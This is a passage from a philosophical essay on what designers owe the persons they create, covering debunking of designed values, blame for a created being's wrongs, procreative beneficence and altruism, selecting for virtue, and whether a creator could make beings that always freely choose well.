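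Pruss (2026), in *We should not make human-like AI*, objects even to a designer who means well. He argues that we make artefacts to serve our purposes, and that making a person for our purposes treats that person as a mere means. He thinks this is true even if our purpose is for the artificial person to live its own free life, because that is still our purpose for it and we have no right to impose one. He adds that designing a person's basic purposes controls that person in a way that nobody has a right to.

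The first objection seems to prove too much, since it would also apply to many parents. They have a child partly because they want someone new to live a free life, and nobody accuses them of using the child. The designer's wish for the transhuman to live freely is also a strange sort of imposition, because the transhuman fulfills it even if it ignores every other wish she had and goes its own way.

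The objection about control is harder to answer, because even a kind designer has to decide what her transhuman will care about. She might try to avoid this by drawing its values from a hat. Suppose one of the twenty tickets is marked "enjoys cruelty". If she removes it, she is choosing the transhuman's values again. If she leaves it in and makes a hundred transhumans, she can expect about five of them to enjoy cruelty. Because she could have prevented that, leaving their values to chance is also a choice. Pruss can reply that she should make nobody, which is what he recommends for artificial persons. But if embryo editing became cheap and reliable, ordinary parents would be in a similar position, since declining to edit would be a decision about what their children were like.

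### Can the created being trust its values?

A transhuman could be completely free and still wonder whether its values were any good. Humans have a version of this worry, which *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) introduces with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. You no longer have a good reason to hold the belief, because the pill would have had the same effect wherever baobabs came from. The belief could still be true, and in fact one species does grow wild in Australia.

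Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection has affected our values in much the same way. People who thought they had strong reasons to feed their own children left more descendants than people who didn't. That explains why most of us think so, whether or not it is true. If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone values, we have no reason to suppose that knowing them would have helped our ancestors reproduce. It would then be a remarkable coincidence if natural selection had led us to them.

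We can explain why devoted parents had more surviving children without mentioning any moral truth about devotion. A moral realist might reply that we evolved to see moral truths just as we evolved to see cliffs, but an explanation of why seeing cliffs helped our ancestors survive has to mention cliffs, because people who didn't notice them fell off.

A transhuman built for its designer's fitness has at least as much reason as humans do to doubt its values. It might be convinced that the life of its designer's daughter matters more than the lives of two strangers, and then learn from the design notes that the designer gave it this conviction because the daughter carries half of her genes. She would have done so whether or not the conviction was true. The notes are more direct evidence than humans have about where their values came from. Humans have only a general theory about what happened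 to their distant ancestors, and centuries of argument have since changed what they value.

The transhuman doesn't have to doubt all its values. Dale and Saad distinguish arguments that cast doubt on all our values from those that cast doubt on only some. For example, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undercuts egoism but not an impartial concern for everyone. The transhuman could reason similarly. The notes explain why it favours the daughter. But suppose it has also asked why her pain should count for more than a stranger's, and has found no good answer. The notes don't explain away that conclusion, unless the designer arranged for it to reach that too.

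Chosen values can also be more trustworthy than inherited ones. If a botanist had looked up where baobabs grow before making the pill, learning about the pill would give you some reason to keep your belief. Similarly, a designer might think hard about what is right and give her transhuman the values she thinks are best supported. Natural selection can't consider the question. Her judgement comes from an evolved mind, so the transhuman would still inherit some of her mistakes, but the mere fact that she chose its values would give it no extra reason to doubt them. It should ask whether she would have chosen differently if the reasons had been different.

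Street's own solution was to give up the idea that moral truths are independent of what people value. On her constructivist view, they depend on people's attitudes, somewhat as the rules of etiquette do, and nobody worries that everyone might be wrong about those. If what the transhuman ought to do depends on its own values, learning where they came from needn't undermine them. But this also means, uncomfortably, that the designer could make it true that the transhuman ought to serve her genes by making its devotion to them firm enough to survive any amount of reflection.

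Dale and Saad point out that such views don't protect every value. On one version, the moral facts are whatever people's attitudes would become after reflection with full information, which would include the design notes. If the transhuman would stop favouring the daughter after reading the notes and thinking them over, then favouring her was already wrong by its own standards.

### Who has to answer for the result?

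Suppose a transhuman robs a neighbour because its designer made it willing to steal for her family. If the transhuman understood that the theft was wrong and could have stopped itself, both it and the designer can be fully to blame. Blaming the designer doesn't have to reduce the transhuman's blame, though people sometimes talk as if there were a fixed amount to divide between them. The participants in Phillips and Shaw's second study didn't judge this way, since they blamed the workers less when the plan succeeded but blamed the government about as much as before.

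The thief's designer is harder to excuse than a thief's mother. The mother didn't want a thief and had no reliable way to prevent one. The designer may have wanted the thefts. Even if she didn't, she might have made a transhuman that cared only about her family, knowing that it would steal if they became poor. A designer who never thought about the neighbours would be careless rather than malicious, but she would still have to explain why she hadn't.

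The designer doesn't have to answer for everything the transhuman does for the rest of its life. If it gives up stealing at thirty because it has come to care about the neighbours, and starts again at fifty to pay its gambling debts, the later thefts may have very little to do with the values she gave it. How much she has to answer for depends on what she could have foreseen and how far the transhuman has since made up its own mind.

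The transhuman might say in its defence that its designer made it this way. That isn't enough to excuse it, because any thief can say something similar about genes and upbringing. It would have a much better excuse if she had made it unable to understand what was wrong with stealing, but a man born with the same inability through a chance mutation would have the same excuse. Neither of them would be to blame for the thefts. The neighbours could still blame the transhuman's designer, whereas there may be nobody to blame for what the man did.

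## Do creators owe their creations a moral success?

Goetz's reader asked why a designer should care about the moral success of the transhumans. A transhuman that robs a neighbour may have its own complaint against the designer, since she gave it the values that made it a thief. Whether she owes the transhumans moral success depends on what moral success is.

Three hypothetical transhumans live in a town where slavery is legal. The first returns runaway slaves to their owners, as the law requires, and the whole town thinks well of it. The second hides runaways out of compassion, without ever asking whether it should. It does the right thing and goes to prison. The third returns runaways until one tells it about her life, and then it decides that the law is wrong.

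Each has succeeded in a different way. The first has a moral code that works in its society, the second acts rightly, and the third can find and correct its own moral errors.

### Acting rightly

If a designer has a duty to make beings that act rightly, she owes it mainly to the people they will affect. We can explain this duty without a special theory of creation, because building a transhuman that will rob people is wrong for much the same reason as keeping a savage dog beside a school.

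It is harder to show that the designer owes moral success to the transhuman itself. Virtue doesn't always benefit whoever has it, though a thief may well lose its friends and its liberty. But if prison were the only problem, the designer could solve it by making a thief that never got caught, which would leave the neighbours worse off than before. So the transhuman has a claim to be good, and not just to stay out of trouble, only if moral goodness is part of its welfare. Theories of welfare disagree about whether it is.

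A designer can owe at most a good start, because nobody can owe anyone a guarantee of good behaviour. If a couple bring up their daughter carefully and she embezzles from her employer at forty, they haven't failed in their duty to her or to the employer.

### A code that works

How well a moral code works depends on its owner's circumstances. Douglas and Devolder (2013) point out in *Procreative Altruism* that compassion may help other people when a parent has it, but perhaps not when a judge does. A soldier's violent aggression may do good in a just war and harm in an unjust one.

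Suppose a designer makes a transhuman that never lies and believes whatever people tell it. It would do well among others of its kind. But if she sends it to live in a city where every seller asks for twice what he expects to get, it will pay double for everything. Here the transhuman itself has the complaint, because it bears the cost and she could have foreseen it.

The first transhuman in the slave town shows that fitting in isn't enough. One commenter on *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity (or, What kind of sex is most moral?)* took Goetz to be saying that people call a behaviour moral because it works. That might explain why the town approved of returning runaway slaves, but it wouldn't make returning them right.

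A more useful idea in the same thread is that we could identify a good moral system and then try to change conditions so that it benefits the people who follow it. If the city made sellers display fixed prices, the honest transhuman would pay the same as everybody else. A designer can therefore look after her transhuman by giving it a moral code that suits its society or by finding it a society where its code serves it well.

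Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, also emphasises conditions, arguing that anyone who creates a new kind of intelligent being is responsible for ensuring that it can flourish. Part of the argument is that general intelligence may be a liability. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for over 450 million years without it, while humans have existed for about 300,000 years and already face threats of their own making. This is a reason to consider how intelligent beings might harm themselves, but a lineage's survival is weak evidence about whether its members have good lives.

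### Correcting its own errors

A well-meaning designer in the slave town might believe that runaways belong to their owners. If her transhuman can't revise the values she gives it, it will return runaways for the rest of its life. The runaways would suffer most, but the transhuman would also have spent its life doing serious wrong because of her mistake. She therefore seems to owe it to both to give the transhuman the ability to correct moral errors. Schwitzgebel and Garza's extended period for exploring other values would give the transhuman a chance to use that ability.

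The same ability could lead a transhuman to talk itself out of values that were right. Suppose a value the designer installs has a 20% chance of being mistaken, and a transhuman that can reconsider its values would correct half of the mistaken ones but abandon 5% of the correct ones. If the designer makes the value permanent, the transhuman has a 20% chance of ending up with a mistaken one. If she lets it reconsider, the chance is 14%, which is the 10% chance that it keeps a mistaken value plus the 4% chance that it abandons a correct one.

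With the same rates of correction and abandonment, letting it reconsider is better whenever she is less than about 91% sure that the value is right. These numbers are invented, but they suggest she needn't treat every value the same way. She can be very sure that torturing people for fun is wrong, and much less sure how a transhuman should divide its time between friends and strangers.

The designer also can't give a being the ability to find its own mistakes without giving it some values. A being that didn't care whether its beliefs were true, and felt nothing when a runaway described her life, would have no reason to look for its mistakes.

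### Where the duty might come from

The neighbours' claims rest on an ordinary duty not to harm people, but the transhuman's claims need another basis, because the transhuman wouldn't have existed if the designer had built something else.

Immanuel Kant argued in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that because parents bring a person into the world on their own initiative and without that person's consent, they have an obligation to make the child content with its condition, as far as they can. He thought they may not destroy the child as if it were their property, or abandon it to chance. He also thought parents should educate their children morally, because otherwise they would be to blame for the neglect. So in Kant's view, parents owe their child help towards moral success as well as happiness.

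Missing consent is an awkward basis for these duties, since nobody could have consented to being created. *Kant's Justification of Parental Duties* (2016) reads Kant's duty to make a child happy as an ad hoc attempt to compensate for the guilt of having created a person who needs happiness. On this reading, Kant's remarks imply arguments against having children at all, and he avoids that conclusion only through his view that nature has purposes.

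We can keep much of what Kant wanted without saying parents are guilty of anything. Suppose you take a small child out to sea in a boat. The child may enjoy the trip, and you may have done nothing wrong by going, but you have to bring the child back because you put them where they can't look after themselves. Similarly, a designer who creates a being with needs it can't meet alone has to help it meet them.

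Contentment is a poor measure of whether a designer has met her duty to the being she creates. Human parents can't do much to change a child, so they have to make it content mostly by improving its circumstances. A designer can change the being instead. She could put a created launderer in a windowless basement and make it love basements. This would fit the wording of Kant's duty to make a child content, but hardly what he meant by it.

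In a 2015 paper on the rights of artificial intelligences, Schwitzgebel and Garza compared the maker of an artificial person to a parent and to a god who creates living beings. They argued that the maker would owe that person more than we owe a human stranger, because the maker would be responsible for the person's existence and for much of what the person was like. The comparison with a god suits a designer better, because a parent can often blame bad luck for how a child turned out.

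A sceptic could accept that creators have a duty not to make anyone miserable but deny that they owe anything more. Someone who gives you a small house doesn't owe you a large one, and on this view someone who gives you a life doesn't owe you a better one. The sceptic can add that we don't usually think causing a child to exist is enough to make someone responsible for its upbringing. Few people think a sperm donor has to teach the child to be honest. The couple who raise the child have that duty, because they took it on. *Parenthood and Procreation* likewise treats creating a child, becoming a parent and being a parent as separate stages that raise different ethical questions.

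The donor can leave the child's upbringing to others because he expects somebody to do it. A designer who switches on a transhuman in an empty building has no reason to expect that. If nobody else has agreed to look after it, the designer who made it dependent is the obvious person to do so.

The sceptic's standard also seems too low. It permits what Kavka's couple did, since their slave child had a life worth living and wasn't miserable. But the sceptic is right that the duty has limits, and the boat example doesn't imply that you must give the child the best possible day out. The designer's duties depend on the needs she gives the being. If she makes it sociable, she should give it company and the dispositions to get on with others. If she makes it able to ask whether it is acting rightly, she shouldn't make it unable to act on the answer.

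### The child's good and other people's

When these claims conflict, a designer has to decide how much of a created being's welfare to give up for the sake of others. Philosophers have discussed this mostly with IVF in mind, where a couple may have to choose which of several embryos to implant.

Julian Savulescu proposed the principle of Procreative Beneficence in 2001 and later defended it with Guy Kahane. According to this principle, couples who have decided to have a child, and who can select which one, have a significant moral reason to choose the child who can be expected to have the best life. Other reasons can outweigh this one.

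Procreative Beneficence has to avoid the non-identity problem, since choosing a different embryo means having a different child. *Is there a moral obligation to conceive children under the best possible conditions* explains that Savulescu and Kahane can appeal to impersonal grounds, as Parfit did when he compared outcomes. But *Procreating in an Overpopulated World* notes that breaking an impersonal principle doesn't wrong the child. The principle therefore gives a designer a reason to create beings with good lives, but it doesn't show that she owes them anything.

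Some critics think the principle is too demanding for parents. Under weaker alternatives, parents should prefer a child whose life will be worth living, or good enough, or the child who will suffer least. Douglas and Devolder noticed that all these principles concern only the child. They imagine a couple with two embryos, which would become Paul and Liza. Paul's genes would incline him to free-ride, which means breaking useful rules of cooperation whenever it benefits him. For example, he would be more likely to break a promise if nobody would find out. Both would have good lives, and Paul's would be slightly better, but Liza would do much more for other people.

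Most of us would think the couple have some reason to choose Liza. Douglas and Devolder account for this with a principle they call Procreative Altruism, under which parents have a significant moral reason to select a child who can be expected to contribute more to other people's well-being, or detract less from it, than any other child they could have. They propose adding it to whichever principle we adopt about the child's own good.

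Suppose embryo A would have a lifetime welfare of 80 and no effect on anyone else. Embryo B would have a welfare of 76 and add 10 to others' welfare.

| Principle about the child's own good | Choice without Procreative Altruism | Choice with it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best life | A | Depends on how much weight others get |
| Choose the best life, and consider others only to break ties | A | A |
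| Choose any life that is good enough (at least 70) | Either | B |
| Choose any life worth living | Either | B |

Douglas and Devolder deliberately leave open how much weight other people's welfare should get. If each point of it counts *w* times as much as a point of the child's, B is the better choice in the first row when 76 + 10*w* > 80, which means *w* is more than 0.4. A couple could care about their own child twice as much as about everybody else (*w* = 0.5) and still choose B.

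A third embryo, C, is more like Paul. It would have a welfare of 84 but reduce other people's welfare by 10. Procreative Beneficence by itself favours C over the other two. The couple should reject C in favour of A if *w* is more than 0.4, the same threshold as before. But many people think it matters more to avoid harming others than to benefit them. Someone who gave harms a weight of 1 and benefits a weight of 0.3 would score A at 80, B at 79 and C at 74, and would choose A.

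Douglas and Devolder give a reason to doubt that parents should put their own child first when they are selecting which child to have. The parents haven't yet formed a relationship with any of the possible children, and choosing B doesn't make B worse off, because B would otherwise not have existed. Choosing C does make other people worse off than they would have been. So strangers may have the clearest complaint about a choice between embryos. If a couple instead edited their only embryo to make it more generous, and this somewhat reduced its welfare, they would have to answer to the child as well.

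### When everyone chooses the best life

Procreative Beneficence can also be self-defeating. Being tall may help a child mainly because it makes the child taller than others. If all parents select for height, nobody gains this advantage, but everyone still has the inconveniences of being tall.

Selfishness can work the same way. Suppose 100 couples each have to choose between an embryo like A and one like B, and each B contributes 10 points, shared equally among the other 99 children. If every couple chooses A, each child has a welfare of 80. If every couple chooses B, each child has 76 of its own and receives 10 from the others, for a total of 86. But a single A among 99 Bs would have 80 + 10 = 90. Each couple can do better for their own child by choosing A, whatever the others choose, but if they all do so, every child has 80 instead of 86.

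Procreative Altruism would solve this problem if the couples gave enough weight to other people's children. A designer who makes all 100 transhumans herself doesn't need it for this purpose. Even if she cared only about their welfare, she would choose B for all of them because 86 is more than 80.

One objection is that Procreative Altruism uses the child as a means to benefit others. Douglas and Devolder reply that their two principles together still require parents to consider the child's own good, and that nobody objects when a couple have a second child partly to give the first company. This reply seems right for embryo B, whose life would be nearly as good as A's. It wouldn't defend the designer who cares only about her own fitness, since she gives no weight to the transhuman's good and very little to anyone outside her family.

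Benefiting others is also different from being good. Jakob Elster suggested in 2011 that we have a moral reason to prefer a child whose blood group lets it donate to almost anyone. That child can be expected to help more people, but it isn't more virtuous than other children. A designer could therefore follow Procreative Altruism fully without giving her transhumans any moral success.

### Selecting for virtue

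Other philosophers have considered selecting for morality itself. Faust (2008), in *Should we select for genetic moral enhancement?*, imagines that some people naturally carry the "MoralKinder haplotype", a set of genetic variants that people tend to inherit together. It makes them more moral than average, for instance by making them less inclined to steal. Nobody has found such a haplotype. Faust asks whether it would be permissible, or even obligatory, for couples to choose embryos that have it.

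The haplotype occurs naturally, so nobody can object that selecting it puts something alien into a child. Faust also considers an opposite haplotype that would make a child a sociopath, and doubts that many parents would want it. If it would be wrong to select that haplotype, it is hard to see why morality should be irrelevant when parents select the original one.

The harder problems are social. Children who take principled stands may come under pressure from classmates who don't, and Faust thinks we would need to check that they didn't grow up with higher rates of mental illness or addiction. Parents might also work out from children's behaviour which ones lacked the haplotype, and stop their own children playing with them. It might take a generation or two for the haplotype to become common enough to reduce this divide, and until then some of the most moral children might find it hard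 to get along with their classmates.

Mark Walker, who later imagined the robot nanny, proposed a research programme in *Genetic Virtue* (2003) to find out whether real genes could do something similar. He later called it the Genetic Virtue Project. Philosophers would describe how people with a given virtue behave, psychologists would find out who has it and how heritable it is, and geneticists would look for the genes involved. Parents could then select embryos with those genes or edit embryos to have them. His examples of virtues were truthfulness, justice and caring.

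Walker thought the programme could accommodate demanding ideas of virtue. Suppose that 60 people in a group of 100 reliably tell the truth. If five of them get no pleasure from it, five don't properly know what they are doing and five are compulsive truth-tellers, the other 45 have the virtue in Aristotle's sense. The geneticists would study those 45.

Walker acknowledged that his evidence for the heritability of virtues was circumstantial. Some of it came from apes that give false food calls to mislead their companions. The better evidence was that personality traits often have a heritability of 30 to 50%, meaning that genetic differences account for that share of the variation between people. One of these traits is agreeableness, which includes being helpful and compassionate.

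Embryo selection can still do very little with such traits. Walker mentioned early reports linking individual genes to sensation-seeking, but later and larger studies mostly failed to confirm such findings. In a 2025 study of more than 600,000 people, Ted Schwaba and colleagues found that common genetic variants accounted for only about 5 to 9% of the variation in each of five broad personality traits, including agreeableness. If a test for agreeableness captured the full 9%, and a couple chose the highest-scoring of five embryos, their child would on average be about a quarter of a standard deviation more agreeable than one chosen at random. That is roughly the difference between the middle of the population and the sixtieth percentile. A real test would do worse, and agreeable people aren't always honest or fair. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening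 into clinical care* adds that the "best" embryo may not lead to a pregnancy.

Parents already try to make their children truthful, just and caring. Walker's main ethical argument is that any objection to doing this with genes would apply equally to doing it by upbringing. For example, the question of who decides what counts as a virtue also arises for schools. His argument doesn't depend on how well genetic selection works.

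This is a good reply to people who object to influencing a child's values at all. It is less convincing as a reply to worries about mistakes. A school that has been teaching children to obey authority too readily can change its lessons next term, but parents who had selected for obedience would have to wait for the next generation to correct the mistake. Children selected for obedience might also be less likely than most to point out the problem.

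### The freedom to do wrong

John Harris, who defends many other kinds of enhancement, objected in 2011 to technologies that would make people good by making them unable to do wrong. He drew on Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes human beings able to resist temptation but "free to fall". Harris thought that if people couldn't fall, doing good would no longer be a choice, and there would be no virtue in it.

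Selecting embryos wouldn't determine a child's character. Walker argued that genes only influence character, so a child with the right genes might find caring easier to learn but could still grow up callous. He also argued that a virtuous man's clone could be virtuous too, much as Petersen argues about a molecular duplicate. *Genetically engineered people* (2016) defends Walker against the argument that selecting for virtue takes away freedom, and agrees that using genes to make virtue more likely is morally no different from using a child's environment.

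Walker argues that we should teach people to be good even if they deserve less credit when goodness comes easily to them. In Walker's example, identical twins are adopted into different societies. Jill grows up among vicious people, and Lil among people who take great trouble to teach her the virtues. If both turn out equally virtuous, Jill may deserve more praise, but Walker thinks it would be absurd to stop teaching children to be good so that more of them could be like Jill.

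Harris's objection has more force against a designer who makes wrongdoing impossible, but even then, it is unclear that every such limit takes away something valuable. Most fathers could not bring themselves to drown their babies for any amount of money, and we don't think this makes them less free or less admirable. The interests of potential victims count too. If a designer leaves a transhuman able to murder so that its restraint will be worth more, the transhuman may murder someone.

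Harris also argued, without relying on the value of freedom, that the traits that lead people to do wrong are often the ones they need to do right. A transhuman that couldn't feel hostile to anyone would never start a fight, but it might stand by while a bully beat up a child. This is a good reason to be careful about which traits to remove, but not a reason to keep them all, since some people get angry with bullies without becoming bullies themselves.

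### Could a creator make beings that always choose well?

Philosophers of religion have long discussed a more ambitious design, in which people always freely choose what is good. In 1955, J. L. Mackie argued that the existence of evil is inconsistent with an all-powerful and wholly good God. Believers often replied that God had to allow evil so that people could be free. Mackie pointed out that people sometimes freely choose what is right, and argued that if they can do so once, there is no contradiction in their doing so every time. So he asked why God couldn't have made people this way.

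Alvin Plantinga, whose best-known reply appeared in 1974, agreed that such people are possible. But he denied that God could create them just by deciding to. Plantinga imagined a politician called Curley who would take a bribe if he were offered one and left free to decide. God can stop him, or make sure nobody offers the bribe, but can't bring it about that Curley is offered it, is left free and turns it down, because a free choice is up to Curley. Plantinga then suggested that everyone God could have created might be like this, so that each of them would freely do at least one wrong thing. He called this condition transworld depravity. He only needed it to be possible, because he was replying to the charge that God and evil can't exist together.

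Whether this answers Mackie depends on what freedom is. Plantinga assumes that an act is free only if nothing before it settles what the person will do. If people can be free in a deterministic universe, as Fischer's treatment of the goddess Diana suggests, a creator like her could work out which zygotes would grow into people who always chose well, and make only those. She couldn't excuse making a cruel Ernie by saying she had wanted him to be free, because a kind Ernie would have been just as free.

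If Plantinga is right about freedom, no designer can guarantee that a free being will always choose well. A human designer would lack Diana's foresight anyway, but she can still affect how likely her transhumans are to go wrong. Suppose a transhuman will face 1,000 serious temptations in its life and has a 1% chance of giving in to each. It will do about ten serious wrongs. If the designer reduces the chance to 0.1%, it will do about one. It can still do wrong each time, and it has only a 37% chance of never giving in. Most of her transhumans will therefore do something seriously wrong, so she should also make sure that they can recognise it and want to put it right.
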